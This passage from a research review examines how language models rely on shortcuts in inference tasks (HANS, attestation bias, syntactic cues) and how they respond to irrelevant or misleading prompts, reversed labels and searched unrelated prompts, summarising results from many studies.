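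Chain of thought had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs from 80% to 94%, with almost no loss on entailed ones, but lowered accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%. The reasoning prompt offered three labels, two of which count as non-entailment, so random guessing would have scored 67%. One failed example suggests that the shortcut can become a step in the written reasoning. Given the premise "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor" and the hypothesis "The judge knew the lawyer", the model first wrote that the premise implies that the judge knew the lawyer, and then concluded that the hypothesis was true.

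Chain of thought did not make LLaMA2-Chat-13B better at telling entailed constituent pairs from non-entailed ones, though Yuan and colleagues credit it with a much larger gain here. The model stopped answering "entailment" to nearly every pair, which raised its accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 0.8% to 41.7% but lowered it on entailed pairs from 95.9% to 53.9%. Its average stayed at 48%.

GPT-4o, a later model, did better on HANS, scoring 82% without worked examples, compared with 91% on MNLI (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025, *When Does Meaning Backfire?*). Adding a formal outline of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. Min and colleagues found that the outlines exaggerated small differences between sentences, which led GPT-4o to answer "non-entailment" more often. The gain on HANS therefore doesn't indicate better understanding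 either.

### The negation test

Shortcut Suite's negation test is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the end of each hypothesis. The phrase is always true, so the correct label should stay the same, but a model that associates "not" with contradiction may change its answer. When GPT-4 was given only the question, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%.

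However, two of the six phrases are not tautologies. "Nothing comes from nothing" is a philosophical claim, and "history never change" is ungrammatical and arguably false. A premise about a lawyer entails neither of them. Each phrase was equally likely to appear, so "neutral" is a defensible answer for about a third of the originally entailed pairs.

The odd wording alone could also lower accuracy. GPT-4 scored 67.4% on the position test, which repeats phrases like "red is red" five times and adds no negation. A set with a single true phrase and no negation word would help separate the two effects, but Shortcut Suite doesn't have one. The type of error is better evidence for a negation shortcut, because GPT-4 and LLaMA2-Chat-13B both chose "contradiction" more often after the negated phrases were added. However, LLaMA2-Chat-13B's accuracy did not fall (54.3% before, 54.6% after).

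### Word overlap in metaphors

Overlap can also affect accuracy in a way that differs from the HANS shortcuts. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested seven open models on inference from metaphors. For example, "Her mind is a steel trap" entails "She remembers everything, no matter how insignificant". They also had another model rewrite the metaphors in literal language, which one might expect to make the task easier. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the seven, it made the task harder on all five datasets. The table shows its accuracy with chain of thought and the average edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the premise into the hypothesis. A low distance means high overlap:

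| Dataset | Accuracy, metaphor | Accuracy, literal | Distance, metaphor | Distance, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length influence the models more than metaphor does. Within each dataset, accuracy falls as overlap decreases, but the comparison between datasets is less clear. Meta4XNLI has by far the largest distance and still scores about 90%. However, its sentences are about twice as long, and the distance measure doesn't correct for length. Some rewrites also changed the correct label. One replaced a fashion designer's "muse" with someone who "worked as a model" for the designer, which no longer entails that she was a muse.

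Some examples show the opposite of what the word-overlap shortcut tested by HANS would produce. "Came the Spring with all its blunder" does not entail "Came the Spring with all its splendor", although only one word differs. A model that equated overlap with entailment would accept the pair, but Qwen2.5-72B correctly rejected it and accepted it only after the rewrite reduced the overlap. The one difference that matters may be easier to find when two sentences are nearly identical.

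### Judging by familiar facts

Pretraining can also create a shortcut called *attestation bias*, in which a model judges entailment partly by whether the hypothesis is familiar as a fact, regardless of the premise. For example, "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", because a company can own something it built itself, but a model that has often read about the purchase may answer that it does.

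McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, named the bias and tested for it in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. They first asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. Then they kept the names in the premise but replaced its verb phrase with a random one. For the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas". The correct answer for almost all the new pairs was "no entailment", though a manual check found that about 10% were entailed by accident. All three models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had judged the hypothesis to be true.

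In a second experiment, McKenna and colleagues replaced only the names in each example. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if the names are changed to Helsinki and Granny Smith apples. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the entailments with the original names, 67% with random names that are rare in the news, and 55% with random names that are common there. They infer that names help a model retrieve memorised statements, and that frequent exposure to a name in training can interfere with new inferences about it. Some of the drop may be due to the implausibility of sentences such as the one about Helsinki exporting apples, but GPT-3.5 also fell to 76% when neutral labels such as "location X" replaced the names.

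The bias can make benchmark scores misleading. McKenna and colleagues divided the test pairs by whether the bias points to the right label, and scored the models on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Model | Bias gives the right label | Bias gives the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 |

These figures come from a difficult dataset in which entailment holds in only one direction. On pairs from the first RTE test, PaLM-540B scored 87.1 and 83.4, so the size of the effect varies considerably between datasets.

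Telling the models to ignore what they already knew changed little, which suggests that they had not simply misread the task as asking whether the hypothesis was true in the real world. They also had a second bias toward accepting inferences whose premise used a rarer phrase than the hypothesis. This shortcut often works because specific words are usually rarer than the general words they entail, as with "sprint" and "run".

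Attestation bias resembles the hypothesis-only cues in SNLI and MNLI, but *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it to pretraining rather than to the dataset. A cleaner NLI dataset would therefore not remove the bias from a model, although it could make the bias easier to detect.

### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked for a shortcut in the grammar of the question. They describe a sentence by its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb for "Where is Paris located?" If many training questions about geography share this pattern, a model may learn to connect the pattern with geography and name a country whatever the other words mean. To test this, they used five versions of each question:

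| Version | Example | Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Kept | Kept |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Kept | Kept |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Kept | Broken |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Kept | Broken |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Changed | Kept |

A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may be relying on the pattern.

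For a controlled test, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact had its own pattern, and the wording was vague on purpose. Facts about countries, for example, had the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The models then had to complete facts either in the pattern they had trained on (in-domain) or in the pattern of another subject area (cross-domain), such as a country fact in the pattern for artistic genres. The table gives in-domain accuracy first and cross-domain accuracy second, for the instruction-tuned models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights:

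| Version | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonym | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonym | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

Shaib and colleagues argue that the model is not simply recalling memorised pairs such as Paris and France, because a memorised pair should produce high accuracy with every version and in both patterns. Accuracy on the exact wording roughly halved in the wrong pattern. The mistakes also fit the pattern. When the sentence about Catalonia had the form used for stating what kind of thing something is, the 7B model completed it with "province" instead of "Spain".

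"Province" is not a foolish answer, because a sentence that mentions only a "fundamental association" does not specify which fact the tester wants, and training had provided no guide other than the sentence's form. The experiment shows that models can learn to rely on form, but not that they would prefer it to the meaning of a clear question.

The results on disfluent sentences are also evidence against a purely grammatical shortcut. These sentences keep the part-of-speech pattern exactly, yet in-domain accuracy on them was at most 24%. Accuracy was much higher on the antonym sentences, which keep small words such as "is", "to" and "a" from the originals. The models may have learned to recognise those words as well as, or instead of, the sequence of parts of speech.

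Shaib and colleagues next tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction-tuning data. They used Sentiment140, which asks for the mood of a tweet, and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations. They did not know which wordings a model had seen with which items. So if a model answered an item correctly with a given exact wording, they counted that wording as in-domain for the item, and otherwise as cross-domain. Then they replaced words with synonyms and measured accuracy again:

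| Model | Sentiment140, in-domain / cross-domain | e-SNLI, in-domain / cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% / 48% | 61% / 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% / 44% | 53% / 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% / 36% | 44% / 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% / 33% | 84% / 81% |

Sorting the wordings this way could produce a drop on its own. A model that failed on an item with one wording will probably fail again when synonyms replace a few words, whether or not grammar plays a role. The drops are therefore weak evidence of a link between grammar and subject area.

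Shaib and colleagues take Llama 4's steady e-SNLI scores as a sign that it had memorised the items. It may instead have inferred the task from the two sentences and the list of labels, which would also make it insensitive to the wording. They acknowledge that their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative, because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

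### Large models after fine-tuning

The training data in the OLMo-2 experiment did not determine which rule the models should learn. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up the same problem with arithmetic. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples in which the answer equals both the first number plus two and the second number minus two. For example, 8 and 12 give 10. They then tested the model on pairs for which the two rules give different answers, such as 17 and 5, where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first rule 65% of the time and the second 35%.

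Gao and colleagues ran a more realistic test with invented patient histories. Some training cases included a suggested diagnosis that was right 70% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed 66% of new cases correctly without a suggestion but only 37% with a misleading one. The researchers then added a plain-language statement of the right and wrong rules to the training objective. This raised accuracy to at least 96% on the arithmetic task, but only to 45% on the cases with misleading suggestions.

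In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) asked whether training on model-written text strengthens the overlap shortcut in NLI. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B to label MNLI pairs and another to write new pairs, then trained the first on the second's output. Of the new pairs with complete overlap, 92% were labelled "entailment", which made the cue only slightly stronger than in MNLI, and HANS accuracy did not consistently fall. When they selected the new pairs so that overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs dropped towards zero. A large pretrained model can therefore learn the shortcut if its training data is one-sided enough.

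Removing the shortcut also remains difficult. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tests models trained on MNLI and reports a HANS score of 62% for a method that has to find shortcuts by itself, compared with 70% for a method given features designed around HANS.

### Hypothesis cues in the models of 2026

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, provide the closest evidence on current models, though they studied cues in the hypothesis and not the HANS shortcuts. They removed all the nouns from NLI pairs, which leaves many of them impossible for a person to label, and measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model kept:

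$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

Here *s* is accuracy on the altered or intact pairs and *c* is chance accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B scored 89% on intact MNLI pairs and had an *R* of 63, which corresponds to about 68% accuracy without any nouns. Across the seven large models that answered directly, *R* was between 36 and 70 on MNLI. On ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models, *R* was between 14 and 29.

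The models could have done well on MNLI because they had memorised it. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created new pairs from text written after 1 September 2026. Some followed MNLI's instructions to its writers. For others, the instructions ruled out known cues such as negation in contradictions. The table shows *R* for pairs in MNLI's style first and for cue-free pairs second:

| Model | Without nouns | Only nouns and verbs left |
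|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 / 42 | Not tested |

All eight models did better on the pairs in MNLI's style than on the cue-free pairs when nouns were removed, which leaves words such as "not" and "never" in place. The advantage reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, which deletes those words. Memorisation cannot explain this, since no model had seen the pairs. The groups are small, with 168 and 148 pairs, and most pairs had a label from only one volunteer. They also differ in more than their cues, because the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

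Every model scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free pairs, so the models can evidently draw these inferences without the cues. The experiment mainly shows what they rely on when words are missing, and a person forced to guess might rely on the same things.

Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model in the study, was also the only model without a large gap on the older datasets. Its *R* was 43 on MNLI and 38 on ANLI, but these figures come from only 400 pairs per task. On the new pairs, its results were in the same direction as the other models' results.

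No HANS score was found for Grok 4.7 or any other reasoning model from 2025 or 2026, and the newest one found for a prompted model is GPT-4o's 82%. It is therefore unknown whether reasoning models still infer "The lawyer danced" from "The senator near the lawyer danced." GPT-4's mixed results with chain of thought are too old to support a guess either way.

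## Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick tested whether models follow instructions by changing the instruction while keeping the sentence pairs the same. They reasoned that people benefit from a good instruction because they understand it. Someone who reads "Can we infer that ...?" needs few or no examples to work out the task, and should do much worse after reading a misleading or irrelevant instruction. If a model uses instructions the same way, its accuracy should also drop.

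### Five kinds of template

They wrote ten instructive templates, which describe the task properly, and at least five in each of four other categories. In these examples, P is the premise and H the hypothesis:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | P Are we justified in saying that "H"? |
| Moderately misleading (a task related to NLI) | P Can that be paraphrased as: "H"? |
| Extremely misleading (an unrelated task) | P Is this a sports news? H |
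| Irrelevant (no task) | P Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "H"? |
| Null (no added text) | P H |

All the templates used "yes" for entailment and "no" for non-entailment. Webson and Pavlick wrote them before running the tests, so they could not pick the ones with the most striking results. The sentence pairs came from SuperGLUE's two-label version of RTE.

Webson and Pavlick used likelihood scoring to test eight models: ALBERT, three sizes of T5, two sizes of T0, T0++ and GPT-3. ALBERT, a small relative of BERT with 235 million weights, had done best among the small models in their preliminary trials. T0 and T0++ are T5 models with instruction tuning, so comparing them with T5 indicates what that tuning adds.

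In the few-shot tests, the smaller models trained on 4 to 256 labelled pairs and the 11-billion-parameter models on 16. Each of these runs was repeated with four different draws of examples. GPT-3 instead received 16 solved pairs in its prompt.

Webson and Pavlick first tested whether accuracy differed among the categories at all, using an analysis of variance and the Kruskal–Wallis test, which does not assume normally distributed scores. They then compared pairs of categories with a *t*-test and a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, using a 5% threshold tightened to account for the number of comparisons. The two pairwise tests always agreed. They acknowledge that failing to find a significant difference does not prove that two categories are equal. Their argument rests on how small the differences were.

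### Accuracy with a few examples

The table gives median accuracy with 16 examples:

| Model | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 67% | 61% | 64% | 68% | 57% |
| T5 (11B) | 67% | 60% | 60% | 64% | 56% |
| T0 (3B) | 72% | 72% | 69% | 72% | 62% |
| T0 (11B) | 79% | 79% | 74% | 79% | 70% |
| T0++ (11B) | 83% | 82% | 81% | 83% | 75% |
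| GPT-3 (175B) | 65% | 65% | 62% | 61% | Below 50% |

No model did significantly better with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones. A remark about zoning placed between the two sentences worked about as well as a description of the task. Misleading templates hurt performance more, but inconsistently. ALBERT did worst with the moderately misleading ones and T0 with the extremely misleading ones. Every model except GPT-3 and the smallest T5 did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one category of misleading template.

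The GPT-3 result is weaker than the others. Because of the cost, Webson and Pavlick ran each template only once, so they compared ten scores from instructive templates with five from irrelevant ones. Such a test could easily miss a real difference of four points.

The irrelevant templates also contained some useful cues. Webson and Pavlick had put the hypothesis in quotation marks and added a question mark, to match the instructive templates. When they removed this punctuation, the accuracy of ALBERT and T0 (3B) dropped substantially with irrelevant templates but hardly changed with instructive ones. The accuracy of T5 (3B) stayed the same with irrelevant templates and improved with instructive ones. At least for ALBERT and T0, the punctuation seems to have helped indicate the task, as an instruction would.

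### Accuracy without examples

Without examples, all the models that lacked instruction tuning scored only slightly above chance, so their results cannot reveal whether they understood the templates. T0 and T0++ did better. Averaging Webson and Pavlick's scores for the individual templates gives:

| Model | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
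| T0 (3B) | 66% | 65% | 65% | 61% | 62% |
| T0 (11B) | 76% | 71% | 61% | 63% | 64% |
| T0++ (11B) | 82% | 73% | 64% | 58% | 62% |

T0 (3B) did about equally well with proper and misleading instructions. T0++ was the only model in the study that did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other category. It had the same number of weights as the larger T0 but was trained on more datasets, so broader instruction tuning may have made it more sensitive to the meaning of its instructions.

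In these tests, T0++ also scored 78% with the question "Is that grammatically correct?" and 77% with "Are we justified in saying ...?" If it had obeyed the grammar question by always answering "yes", it would have scored only 52.7%, so it was evidently doing something closer to inference.

But this comparison pairs the highest-scoring of the five extremely misleading templates with the lowest-scoring of the ten instructive ones. The other nine instructive templates scored between 78% and 87%. With "Is this French?" T0++ scored 48%, and a model that answered that question literally, with "no" every time, would have scored 47.3%. T0++ may therefore have ignored one wrong question and answered another. It may also simply have failed on the second, since it also scored about 50% with three of the irrelevant templates, which gave it no instruction to follow.

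Webson and Pavlick defend the use of single cases. They argue that the existence of some pathological prompts that work as well as proper ones is alarming alone, whatever the averages. T0++ scored 72% on this task when its only instruction was a complaint about inflections in English, and they doubt that a person could do the same.

### Swapping "yes" and "no"

In a second experiment, they varied the target words, using 13 pairs in four groups. The first group used "yes" and "no". The second used near-equivalents such as "true" and "false" or "agree" and "disagree". The third used arbitrary pairs such as "cat" for entailment and "dog" for non-entailment. The fourth reversed the natural meaning, with "no" for entailment and "yes" for non-entailment.

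The choice of answer words mattered much more than the choice of template. With ALBERT's best instructive template and 32 training examples, median accuracy was 22.2 percentage points lower when "yes" and "no" were swapped. T0 (3B) also learned much more slowly with arbitrary or reversed answer words. Webson and Pavlick count this in the models' favour, because reversed words should be harder to learn for a model that is sensitive to word meanings.

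Both models learned considerably more slowly when "yes" and "no" were replaced with near-equivalents such as "agree" and "disagree", and the gap closed only at 256 examples. The target words could also matter more than the instruction. T0 (3B) often did far better when asked whether the paragraph starts with "the", with "yes" and "no" as answers, than when asked the right question with "cat" and "dog" as answers. A person given the second prompt would only need to learn which animal stands for which answer. With many of the arbitrary pairs, the models struggled to reach 60% even after 64 examples.

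Webson and Pavlick compare this with an older experiment in which adults reached 60% in 18 trials while learning to match the larger of two quantities to a star and the smaller to a diamond. Comparing quantities is easier than judging entailment, which gives people an advantage, but the models could go through the same examples many times.

The target-word results may also help explain the earlier ones. Every template in the first experiment, even the misleading ones, used "yes" and "no" as its answers, and these words already fit inference well. The experiment therefore changed the instructions but kept the target words, which were the stronger cue.

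### Lack of competence or lack of compliance

Models could also score equally under good and bad instructions because they cannot do the task or because they ignore the instruction. Webson and Pavlick considered both possibilities.

Lack of competence plausibly explains the results of the untuned models without examples, which could barely do the task under any instruction. Webson and Pavlick therefore relied mainly on the few-shot tests, where accuracy was reasonable. Even in those tests, the models may have used shortcuts instead of judging entailment, in which case a description of entailment would not help them. Webson and Pavlick reply that ALBERT, after training on a few RTE examples, transferred reasonably well to HANS, where the overlap shortcuts fail. They call these results preliminary. Accuracy on HANS was lower after training with misleading templates, especially on non-entailed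 pairs that share all their words.

Accuracy varied across the categories, so the models did not simply ignore the text around the sentences. It is harder to rule out that the models gave the instruction some weight but followed other cues in the examples more easily. Webson and Pavlick answer that, within each draw, every template came with the same examples and therefore the same cues. The differences between templates must therefore involve the templates in some way, perhaps through an interaction with those cues.

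Neither answer solves a problem with the few-shot tests, which is that the training labels were always those for the inference task, whatever the instruction said. If a model learns from 16 such examples to treat the paraphrase question as one about entailment, it has a good reason to disregard the instruction.

The zero-shot tests avoid this problem, but in them a model that obeys the wrong instruction will often still give the right label for inference. One of the researchers labelled 30 RTE training pairs by hand. Seventeen were entailed, one was a paraphrase, and five to eight had a hypothesis that could pass as a summary of the premise. If the paraphrase and the summaries are all entailed, a model that perfectly obeyed the paraphrase question would match the inference labels on 14 of the 30 pairs (47%), and one that perfectly obeyed the summary question would match 18 to 21 (60% to 70%).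 T0++ scored 76% with the paraphrase template and 70% with the summary template. The first score is too high to be explained by obedience alone, but the second fits both obedience and a rather poor attempt at inference. The question about similar words has the same weakness, because entailed pairs tend to share more words.

### Items with opposite answers

Two years later, Webson and Pavlick, with two new colleagues, corrected part of their argument in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). They chose sentence pairs for which the inference task and the stated task have opposite answers. One premise says that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The template then asks whether there are lots of similar words in "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer to that question is "yes", but the answer for inference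 is "no". If a person or model can do both tasks, a single answer therefore shows which one they performed.

Webson and colleagues also tested the assumption about people, which the first study had not done. They used 22 lightly edited templates and 194 items, 50 of them misleading, and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one test item, so that they could not learn the task from earlier ones, and then four control items. Of the 597 responses, the researchers excluded 93 from workers who had finished all five items in less than about 33 seconds, leaving 504. They gave the same test items to T0++, the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model that, unlike T0++, had been trained on NLI.

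People followed the misleading instructions. When the template asked whether the two sentences meant the same thing, they answered that question and scored 0% on inference. With the same template, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on inference, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%, so all four models at least partly disregarded the question. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4 came closest to people, though its scores varied widely between templates. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do inference whatever the question, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent.

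Irrelevant instructions, by contrast, did not stop people from doing the task. With the complaint about inflections, people scored 79%, and the four models scored between 67% and 83%. People apparently assume the task is inference when they see two sentences and the options "yes" and "no". Webson and Pavlick had taken good performance under irrelevant instructions as a sign that models do not use prompts as people do. That argument fails because people also perform well under them, though the argument about misleading instructions still holds.

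In the new design, each misleading template had only five items, and for at least eight of the ten templates the correct inference answer was the same on all five. For the template asking whether the sentences have the same meaning, it was always "yes", so GPT-4's 100% could reflect either inference or a habit of answering "yes" to that question. Five items with mixed answers would have separated the two explanations. Such habits could also account for some of GPT-4's variation between templates.

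Webson and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which students answered 32 items in a row, all with the same instruction. One participant, who was told to judge paraphrases and received no feedback, did so throughout. Another had the same instruction but was told after each item whether the answer was right for inference. This participant soon switched to inference and noticed that the second sentence did not have to cover all the details of the first. With the grammar question, one participant worked out the hidden task from the feedback and another stayed confused. Even without feedback, some began to doubt the question because every sentence was grammatical, and took "grammatically correct" to include whether the statement was true.

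The pilot had only eight students in the condition with feedback, too few to estimate rates reliably. It still supports the objection to the few-shot tests, because the participant who had the paraphrase question did what the trained models had done, and for an understandable reason.

### Wrong labels in the examples

Solved examples are another way to tell a model what to do, and they can be wrong too. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) put 16 solved examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. It tested six models, including GPT-3, each with two ways of computing the answer, on up to 26 datasets. Scores fell by at most about five percentage points, with average losses of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

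Other features of the examples mattered more than correct labels. When Min and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text in the usual way. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing what the texts look like, which answers are possible and how the two are laid out, and much less by pairing each text with its correct answer.

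Models may still use the labels despite this result. In a task with two classes, a random label is right half the time, so random labels don't form a pattern that contradicts the correct one. Several of the models also did little better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so their scores could not fall much. Min and colleagues also tested examples in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than with no examples. MetaICL, a smaller model trained specifically to learn from examples, kept 92% of the improvement it had gained from correctly labeled examples.

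### When models follow reversed labels

A consistent reversal is a stronger test, because the model can learn a rule from it. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the label on every example, so that positive film reviews were labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". Each prompt had 16 examples per class. The correct answers for the test items stayed the same, so a model that follows the examples perfectly should score close to 0%, and one that ignores them should score as before.

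Small models kept most of their accuracy despite the reversal. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed answer about three times out of four. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Min and colleagues' conclusion therefore does not extend to larger models given a consistent wrong rule.

Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". On RTE, Google's PaLM scored near chance with 8 and 62 billion weights, but well above chance with 540 billion. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored over 80%. So the trouble ALBERT and T0 had with "cat" and "dog" is not a general limit of language models, though those two learned from training rather than from examples in the prompt.

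Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest version, but less likely to reverse familiar labels when the prompt did. With reversed labels, the untuned models' accuracy on the original labels fell to as low as 31%, while the tuned models' accuracy never fell clearly below chance. Ordinary instruction tuning uses labels with their natural meaning, so it may teach a model to rely on that meaning.

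*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this explanation. Symbol tuning fine-tunes a model on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, which forces it to learn from the examples what each label stands for. Although the tuning data contained no reversed labels, tuned models of every size became much better at following them, and on some datasets they clearly did so more than half the time.

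Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the reversal test on eight open models with between 1 and 12 billion weights. He reports most fully on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which received up to eight examples:

| Dataset | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight reversed examples | Follows the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90% | 93% | 47% | 53% |
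| IMDB (film reviews) | 92% | 94% | 48% | 52% |
| MNLI | 61% | 78% | 59% | 27% |
| SNLI | 60% | 75% | 54% | 24% |

The first three numeric columns show accuracy measured against the true labels. For the two inference datasets, which have three labels, the reversed examples replaced each label with the next one. The model rarely adopted this rule.

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot reverse their labels. His main evidence is that none of their answers was both correct and consistent with the reversed examples. But a reversed label always differs from the correct one, so no answer could be both. The accuracy figures support a weaker conclusion. Eight examples made Llama 3.1 8B give the reversed answer for about half of the film reviews, and its accuracy fell further with each added example. Jerry Wei and colleagues had used 32 examples for tasks with two classes, so a longer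 prompt might have made Llama reverse more of its answers.

The prompts also kept their original instruction to give the sentiment of the review. A model that did not reverse its labels therefore followed the instruction rather than the examples. The results measure which of these two conflicting signals has the stronger effect, and a low rate of reversal does not necessarily mean that the model failed to understand the prompt.

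### Searching for unrelated prompts that work

Webson and Pavlick wrote their irrelevant templates by hand. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues instead searched for unrelated prompts that work as well as possible. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote 24 candidates meant to be unrelated to the test. A filter rejected any that used forbidden words, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics. They measured how accurately a target model answered labelled questions with each candidate, kept the best five, and had Qwen3.5-27B rewrite them into 24 new ones. They repeated this three times and made the final choice on a separate set of questions.

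The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The step-by-step prompt is a standard request to reason before answering, and PromptWizard is a program that optimises a relevant prompt for each benchmark:

| Target model | Unrelated prompt | Step-by-step prompt | PromptWizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 35.9% | 34.1% |
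| OLMo-3-7B | 57.8% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2% | 59.8% | 68.0% |

The unrelated prompts did about as well as the better of the two alternatives for three models, and clearly better for Qwen3.5-27B. PromptWizard is the fairer comparison, because the unrelated prompts went through a search on labelled questions and the step-by-step prompt did not. Batorski and colleagues' main comparison did not include a prompt with only the question and the required answer format, which would have shown how much the unrelated text contributes. They did test such a prompt with the smallest model on a set of murder mysteries, where it scored close to chance. Adding the role, the tone and the other parts of the unrelated prompt raised the score considerably.

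It is doubtful that these prompts are unrelated to the tests. All of them had to tell the model to answer the user's question, and many describe the task indirectly. A prompt for GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, describes four figures marked A to D. Three cast broken shadows and one casts a solid shadow, and the model must give that figure's letter. The prompt contains no science, but it fairly describes eliminating wrong options. Batorski and colleagues found that their prompts were about as dissimilar to descriptions of the tasks as random text was, but their measure could easily miss a shared structure of this kind.

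The same doubt applies to the prompts that steer a model towards a particular answer. One prompt that makes models choose the first option describes a cave where only "the first breath" leaves a visible cloud. Another, which steers models towards wrong answers, includes a request for the option "that feels like a mistake in the weave". A model that responds to these prompts may be following a metaphor, which is closer to obeying an instruction than to being swayed by irrelevant text.

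A test with gibberish supports this reading. Batorski and colleagues searched for prompts made mostly of meaningless strings, with a few English words asking for a direct answer. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55% with gibberish and 54% with a readable unrelated prompt, so the story hardly affected accuracy. But meaning was essential for making the model choose the first option, which it did 99.7% of the time with a readable prompt and only 57% with gibberish.

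Prompts found for OLMo-3-7B on one benchmark mostly worked poorly on other benchmarks and other models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy fell from 90% with the prompt found for that benchmark to 14% with the one found for MedQA, a medical multiple-choice test. Part of this drop may be due to format, if the MedQA prompt called for a letter where the answer was a number. For Qwen3.5-27B, a single prompt found by searching on all seven benchmarks at once gave the same 73% average as prompts found separately for each benchmark.

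### Commands that conflict with a familiar task

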